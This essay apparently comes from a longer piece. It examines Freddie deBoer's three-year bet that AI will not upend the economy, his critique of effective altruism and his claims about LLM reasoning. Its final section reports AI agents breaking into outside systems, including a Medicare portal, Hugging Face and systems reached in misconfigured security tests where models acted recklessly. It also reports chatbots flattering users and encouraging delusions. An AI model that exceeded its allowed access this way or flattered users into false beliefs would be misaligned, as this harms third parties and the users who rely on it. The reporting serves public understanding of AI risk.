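| Professional and business services have lost no more than 35% of their jobs | A fall of more than 13% a year | 87% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | Share prices more than tripling, or falling by well over half | 87% |

The other conditions cover inflation, profit margins, the pay of computer workers, the value of a college degree, and inequality. Most of the limits are very wide. In a comment under Kling's post, a writer who is evidently deBoer defends the 18 percent limit for unemployment by noting that the rate had reached 15 percent only about five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. He found it hard to set limits that an ordinary disaster would not break.

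DeBoer could still lose because so many conditions must hold. If each of the 17 had a 97 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all would hold would be about 60 percent. Multiplying the April odds gives only 8 percent. But the conditions are far from independent, since a depression would break several at once, while none would break in a quiet three years. If they moved together perfectly, deBoer's chance would equal that of his weakest condition, 71 percent. Traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put his chance of winning at 61 percent on February 23, 2026. Kling independently estimated about 60 percent, leaving aside the job-category condition.

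The odds on the safer conditions are probably too low. An 11 percent chance of unemployment above 18 percent by 2029 is a startling forecast, and one trader thought hardly any of the conditions had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. People have little reason to correct such a price when they would earn only a little play money three years later.

That trader made an exception for the job categories, and so did nearly everyone else. *zeshen's shortform*, on LessWrong, takes deBoer's side on every condition but this one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into fewer than two dozen major groups but more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer did not specify which he meant. No major group is likely to lose half its jobs in three years, but a small occupation might, and one Manifold user suggested interpreters and translators. Kling worried that deBoer could lose because some tiny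 category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

Even in the major groups, reclassifying jobs could break deBoer's condition without anyone losing work. Another trader noted that in 2014 the bureau expected jobs in healthcare support to grow by 23 percent in ten years, and they grew by 88 percent. Part of that growth occurred because the bureau moved personal care aides into the group from another one.

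### Three years or ten

In an interview on February 18, summarised in TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer said that Alexander had objected to the bet's three-year timeframe and proposed ten years, and that they had not reached an agreement. He called the counter-offer a motte-and-bailey, a term Alexander did much to popularise, which means making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

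The charge is unfair to Alexander if his stated forecasts are sincere. His *My AI Opinions*, published four months later, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Allowing time for employers to adopt it, he sees only a 25 percent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of being able to. Multiplying the two 25 percent figures gives about a 6 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and takes over half of knowledge work by 2030, which is already after the bet ends. The two events are probably linked, so the true figure may be higher, but it would hardly justify an even bet.

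In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" around the end of that decade. So he could expect deBoer to win in February 2029 and still expect the economy to be unrecognisable by 2040. The ten-year bet he offered would also have been risky for him, because it would have ended in 2036, before most of these changes.

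DeBoer has better reason to complain about *AI 2027*, the scenario that carries Alexander's name. In *Links For February 2026*, published in the month of the wager, Alexander (2026) reported that the group behind the scenario had made most of its dates three to five years later, with AGI now most likely in the early 2030s. He explains that the group's scenarios used the single most likely year for AGI, which was earlier than the date by which the group gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving. He also says that he gave the original scenario only about a 20 percent chance of being right about the speed. These distinctions are fair, but a reader could easily miss them in a story with a year in its title.

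The company heads fare worse. Thompson quotes Amodei as saying in May 2025 that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". According to TBPN's summary, deBoer attacked a much broader claim, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Newport writes in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that by mid-2026 Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and Amodei was saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones.

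DeBoer's three-year wager is in tension with his 2024 claim that people 25, 50 or 500 years from now would almost certainly not see the 2020s as a turning point. If he believes that, a ten-year bet should worry him little more than a three-year one. The longer bet would need new limits, since an economy growing at an ordinary 3 percent a year gets 35 percent bigger in about ten years, but it would test his disagreement with Alexander much better. Kling thinks deBoer will probably win by 2029 but expects many or all of his benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years.

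### The economy so far, and what the bet leaves out

The early figures favour deBoer. *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, published around May 2026, puts US unemployment at 4.3 percent, far below his limit of 18 percent. According to TBPN, labor productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. Three more years at that rate would raise productivity by about 8 percent, well below the 20 percent that deBoer's terms allow.

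In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), the economist Jed Kolko finds clear effects of AI on business investment, trade and share prices, but not on national employment figures, even though researchers have compared the workers most exposed to AI with everyone else. By mid-2026, then, AI had produced an investment boom but had not transformed the economy.

In his February interview, deBoer defended his expectation of a normal economy by saying that US productivity and GDP are growing about as fast as they did in the mid-1990s, despite the internet and the smartphone. He leaves out the decade after 1995, when productivity grew by about 3 percent a year before slowing again. A technology can speed up growth for years without causing anything like a singularity, and that outcome would be well within his limits.

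DeBoer could win the bet even if unemployment reached 17 percent while GDP grew by 30 percent, which nobody would call normal. He could also lose because of a pandemic, a war or a collapse in demand for translators, none of which would show that Alexander was right about AI. And AI systems could go on proving famous theorems, as they did in 2026, without changing any of the 17 figures.

The bet is least informative about extinction. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AIs become too powerful to stop around 2040, so an ordinary economy in 2029 would be consistent with his 20 percent estimate that they would want humanity gone. People who fear extinction also have little to gain by betting on it, because they couldn't collect if everyone died before the money was due.

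## Speculative dangers and present problems

DeBoer also accuses people who fear an AI catastrophe of drawing attention and money away from ordinary harms. He has made this complaint about journalism, charity and the technology itself, and he thinks people should fear something else.

### A quieter dystopia

*Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet* takes its title from the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. DeBoer expects a much duller future, which he finds scarier because it is more plausible. Algorithms already suggest what to watch on Netflix and which accounts to follow on Twitter. He predicts that they will go on to decide what people buy, "with our apathetic consent", and perhaps later take over parts of government, education and even military power. People would give up control gradually, accepting one convenient suggestion after another until they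 stopped choosing.

His June 2025 essay about writers who hand their work to ChatGPT contains a good example of how this might happen, though he doesn't present it as one. DeBoer won't let a machine write for him because he loves writing, but he sometimes uses an image generator for his posts because he has no skill in art and doesn't much care about it. Most people could give the same reasons for handing over most of what they do. Each decision may be sensible, but someone who makes enough of them will end up deciding very little.

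The 2024 essay is still a forecast. In its last stage, machines hold political and military power because people let them have it. This is close to what many rationalists mean by permanent disempowerment, which they count as a form of doom. DeBoer and these rationalists disagree about how quickly it might happen and whether the machines would need goals of their own, but they agree that people could lose control of their affairs without deciding to give it up.

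### The shell game

DeBoer had made a similar complaint about charity in an essay in late 2023, soon after the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was effective altruism's most famous donor. The essay appeared in his newsletter and on the website Truthdig, which used the harsher title *The Effective Altruism Scam 2.0*.

In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, deBoer argues that everyone who sincerely gives to charity already shares effective altruism's stated aim of doing as much good as possible. He therefore looks for what is distinctive about the movement in its more unusual interests, which include debates about whether termites are sentient, a proposal to drive predators extinct for the sake of their prey, and the AI apocalypse. He concludes that nothing distinctive about the movement is good. He calls it a shell game because it attracts people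 with an obviously worthy aim and then offers them something else.

DeBoer's main example is longtermism, which he describes as a preference for future lives over present ones that becomes, in practice, a fixation on dangerous AI. If someone wants to close public libraries to pay for mosquito nets, he can at least argue with them about what makes a good life. He sees no point in arguing about Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. In what is evidently his own comment under the essay, he accuses the people who will steer the movement of wanting to "sideline poverty and need now" in favour of extinction risk, and calls this repugnant.

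Alexander replied quickly in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, which the SSC Podcast (2023) released as audio on December 4. He defines effective altruists as people who take three steps. They first give away a fixed share of their income, traditionally a tenth, or take a job in a charitable field. They then think as hard about which causes matter most as an investor does about stocks, and finally they act on the answer. Alexander guesses that fewer than a tenth of people take the first step and that at most a tenth of those remaining take each of the next two, which leaves fewer than one person in a thousand. Plenty of alcoholics want to quit, he writes, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. He admits that he probably wouldn't give much himself if he hadn't taken a pledge.

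That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruism merely renames the common wish to do good. DeBoer's complaint about where the movement's reasoning leads is harder to answer. On that point, Alexander says that anyone who attempts a serious calculation will at least feel tempted to put preventing extinction first.

Suppose that mosquito nets save one life for every $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so spending $1 million on AI safety would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 40 million. This comparison counts only people who are already alive, so it doesn't depend on longtermism. But nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure that the money lowers the probability rather than raising it.

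DeBoer comes close to this objection when he quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that the effects of our actions spread so far into the future that we cannot know which will do the most good. Lenman's argument also counts against mosquito nets, which deBoer supports, because their distant effects are just as unknowable. But donors can count the children who don't die of malaria, whereas even the immediate effects of work on AI are in doubt. In *Freddie deBoer is wrong about effective altruism*, Omnizoid reproduces Alexander's list of the movement's achievements, which includes a training method widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, and help in founding Anthropic. Anyone who fears that the race to build AI will kill everybody has reason to question whether those two are achievements.

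Omnizoid also estimates that about half of the movement's money goes to global health and only around a third to longtermist causes, which include preventing nuclear war. These shares are hard to reconcile with deBoer's claim that the movement has turned to "an obsessive focus" on longtermism, though a third is still a lot of money to spend on a danger he considers a fantasy. The estimates date from about the time of his essay, and donors may have changed their priorities since.

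DeBoer doesn't show that the money spent on AI risk would otherwise have gone to the poor. When people complain to Alexander that effective altruists care about AI instead of mosquito nets, he asks whether they give to mosquito nets themselves, and they almost never do. But he also describes donors who spend ten hours on a spreadsheet, fail to choose between a malaria charity and one that works on extinction risk, and give to both. Had they never heard of AI risk, they would presumably have given the whole donation to the malaria charity. So some money within the movement does go to AI risk instead of the poor, and whether that is a scandal depends on how real the danger is.

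### Does a machine god need an introduction?

By February 2026 deBoer had turned his preference for the present into a test for any technology called transformative. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, he argues that if indoor plumbing disappeared tomorrow, nobody would need an essay to explain why it had mattered. Columnists keep writing such essays about AI, which suggests to him that AI matters much less. He says that in 2026 he will not listen to any more predictions about what AI will do and wants proof of what it is doing now.

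DeBoer had made the same demand, with better examples, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. He writes there that cars had utterly changed the American landscape within 25 years of becoming a mass product, and that anyone who climbed a hill at night could see whether the town below had electricity. Looking for changes this visible is a fair test of the claim that AI has already changed everything, and anyone can do it.

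It is much less useful for predicting what AI will do later. One reader replied under the February essay that cars did not insist on anything in 1880, and that Netflix was planning to stream films while its customers were still buying DVDs. Carl Benz did not build his first car until a few years after 1880. DeBoer's own example supports the reader's point. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so if it gets the same 25 years as the car, the deadline is 2047. Even plumbing once needed advocates. Reformers in London campaigned for better sanitation through decades of cholera, and Parliament finally paid for a new sewer system after the stench of the Thames reached its own building in 1858.

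Most inventions that don't look transformative at first never become so. Another of deBoer's readers mentions Google Glass and Meta's virtual-reality goggles. The lack of visible change after three years was therefore only weak evidence in either direction.

The test works even less well for dangers. People who wait for proof that a technology is useful lose some of its benefits in the meantime, but they may die if they wait for proof that it is lethal. DeBoer writes that a real machine god would assert itself and nobody would have to argue for its divinity. MIRI would agree, but on its account, by the time a superintelligence first failed seriously, it could stop anyone from correcting it, so deBoer's proof would arrive too late to use.

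In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman compares people who dismiss the threat from AI to climate deniers, who first said the planet wasn't warming, then that humans weren't responsible, and then that the warming wouldn't be so bad. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because climate scientists could measure the warming and explain how it would do damage, while there is no established theory of how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. But the climate example shows that people can respond to evidence about a process without waiting for its worst result. For AI, that would mean asking whether the systems are becoming more capable and whether they do things their makers did not intend.

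DeBoer doesn't always keep to his own rule. His warning about recommendation algorithms is largely about the world "our children" will grow up in. A Marxist also has a particular reason to think ahead, since ownership of a powerful technology is easier to contest before a few companies control it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage with the subject and ceded the debate to the right.

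### LLMs, reasoning and the predicted bust

DeBoer expects AI to disappoint partly because of how he thinks it works. "LLMs don't reason," he wrote in 2025, adding that they have no mental space for reasoning. In February 2026 he wrote that they predict the next token, or fragment of text, and "neither think nor feel". As evidence, he noted that ChatGPT had lost at chess to a 1970s games console and that another LLM had described a pool hall for patients in the basement of a psychiatric hospital building that did not exist.

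The mathematical results of 2026 are very hard to reconcile with this. In September, Baker (2026) complained in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that he could not finish a blog post on the subject because he kept being interrupted by news. The latest was an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude.

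Experts had not expected the proof either. In July 2025, after an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, though Litt allowed that the obstacles might soon be overcome. Around August 2026, about three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been the week before.

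DeBoer could reply, as he wrote in 2025, that it doesn't matter what LLMs can do because his description concerns how they operate. But in the same paragraph he explained the chess defeat by saying that ChatGPT "literally cannot reason". If losing at chess is evidence about whether LLMs can reason, then proving the Riemann hypothesis is too. Claude could not have succeeded with text that merely sounded like mathematics, because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We can infer little about the computation that selects each token from the fact that a system produces its output one token at a time.

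So deBoer was wrong that LLMs cannot reason, at least in any sense that limits what they can accomplish. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof cannot settle the separate question of whether LLMs feel anything.

AI has also progressed outside mathematics. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at conventional questions about future events. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing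 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

That still leaves nearly three projects in five below a professional standard, which supports deBoer's more modest complaint that an AI loses much of its value if someone has to check everything it produces. A client who can't tell in advance which projects the agent will get right has to inspect them all. Mathematicians can leave much of the checking to a computer, but no program can certify a marketing video or a legal opinion in the same way.

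A long footnote to *The Rage of the AI Guy* describes how the AI boom might end. In deBoer's scenario, companies run short of good training data, more computing power stops producing much better models, and investors lose patience. Programmers use LLMs to edit code but not to write whole programs. Specialised systems outperform general ones, several AI companies flop on the stock market, and only a set of modestly useful tools remains. DeBoer calls this "perfectly plausible" but admits that it is uncertain.

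The technical parts have nonetheless fared badly. Models kept improving through 2026, and they can now write whole programs. Willison (2026), a programmer, describes on his blog how Claude produced a complete game about a raccoon heist from a single request. The financial bust had not arrived by mid-2026 either. It could still come, since deBoer gave no date and an industry can overspend on a product that works, as happened before the dot-com crash, which ruined many companies but did not stop the internet.

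Progress could also level off. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, concedes that it eventually will, but sees no good argument for expecting it to stop at any particular point, including just below human ability. He reminds Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted that AI would keep improving, of a 2022 debate about GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, and GPT-4 soon did. This is a strong reply to anyone sure that the limit is near. But if nobody knows where the limit is, Alexander cannot know that it is far enough above human ability for an AI to become unstoppable.

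DeBoer made his claims about LLMs before most of these results appeared. In his February 18, 2026 interview, he still expected AI's impact to be mundane, according to TBPN's summary.

### Breaches and lawsuits

When deBoer mocked people for worrying about AI in 2023, they could point to few cases in which an AI system had done serious damage on its own initiative, but by late 2026 there were several. Willison gives a timeline of the best-known case, in which OpenAI accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

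*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more cases. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into outside systems during the security tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. This recklessness is very different from a plan to kill everyone, but it is an observed example of AI systems pursuing a goal in ways that their makers did not want, which is one of the steps in MIRI's argument.

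One can accept this without believing in a machine god. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He considers it obvious that current models do things that conflict with human objectives, and asks whose objectives these are, given the wealth and influence of the people who run the companies. DeBoer could adopt this position without giving up much of his politics.

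The breaches also complicate deBoer's claim that imagined dangers crowd out real ones, because one breach drew attention to a speculative danger. Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, had resigned over the risk of human extinction. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that he thought little of the resignation as news, but it became a national story after the Hugging Face breach.

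DeBoer has been more successful in predicting ordinary harms. In his 2025 footnote, he expected that some people would become too attached to chatbot "companions", whatever happened to the industry. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations, none of which depends on superintelligence.

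In *The Rage of the AI Guy* deBoer described a trivial version of the same problem. He had misremembered the contestants on an old television show, and ChatGPT agreed with him, confidently supplying details about people who had never appeared on it. This was harmless, but a chatbot that agrees as readily with someone losing touch with reality can do serious harm. This is difficult for developers to prevent because, as MIRI emphasises, good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour later.
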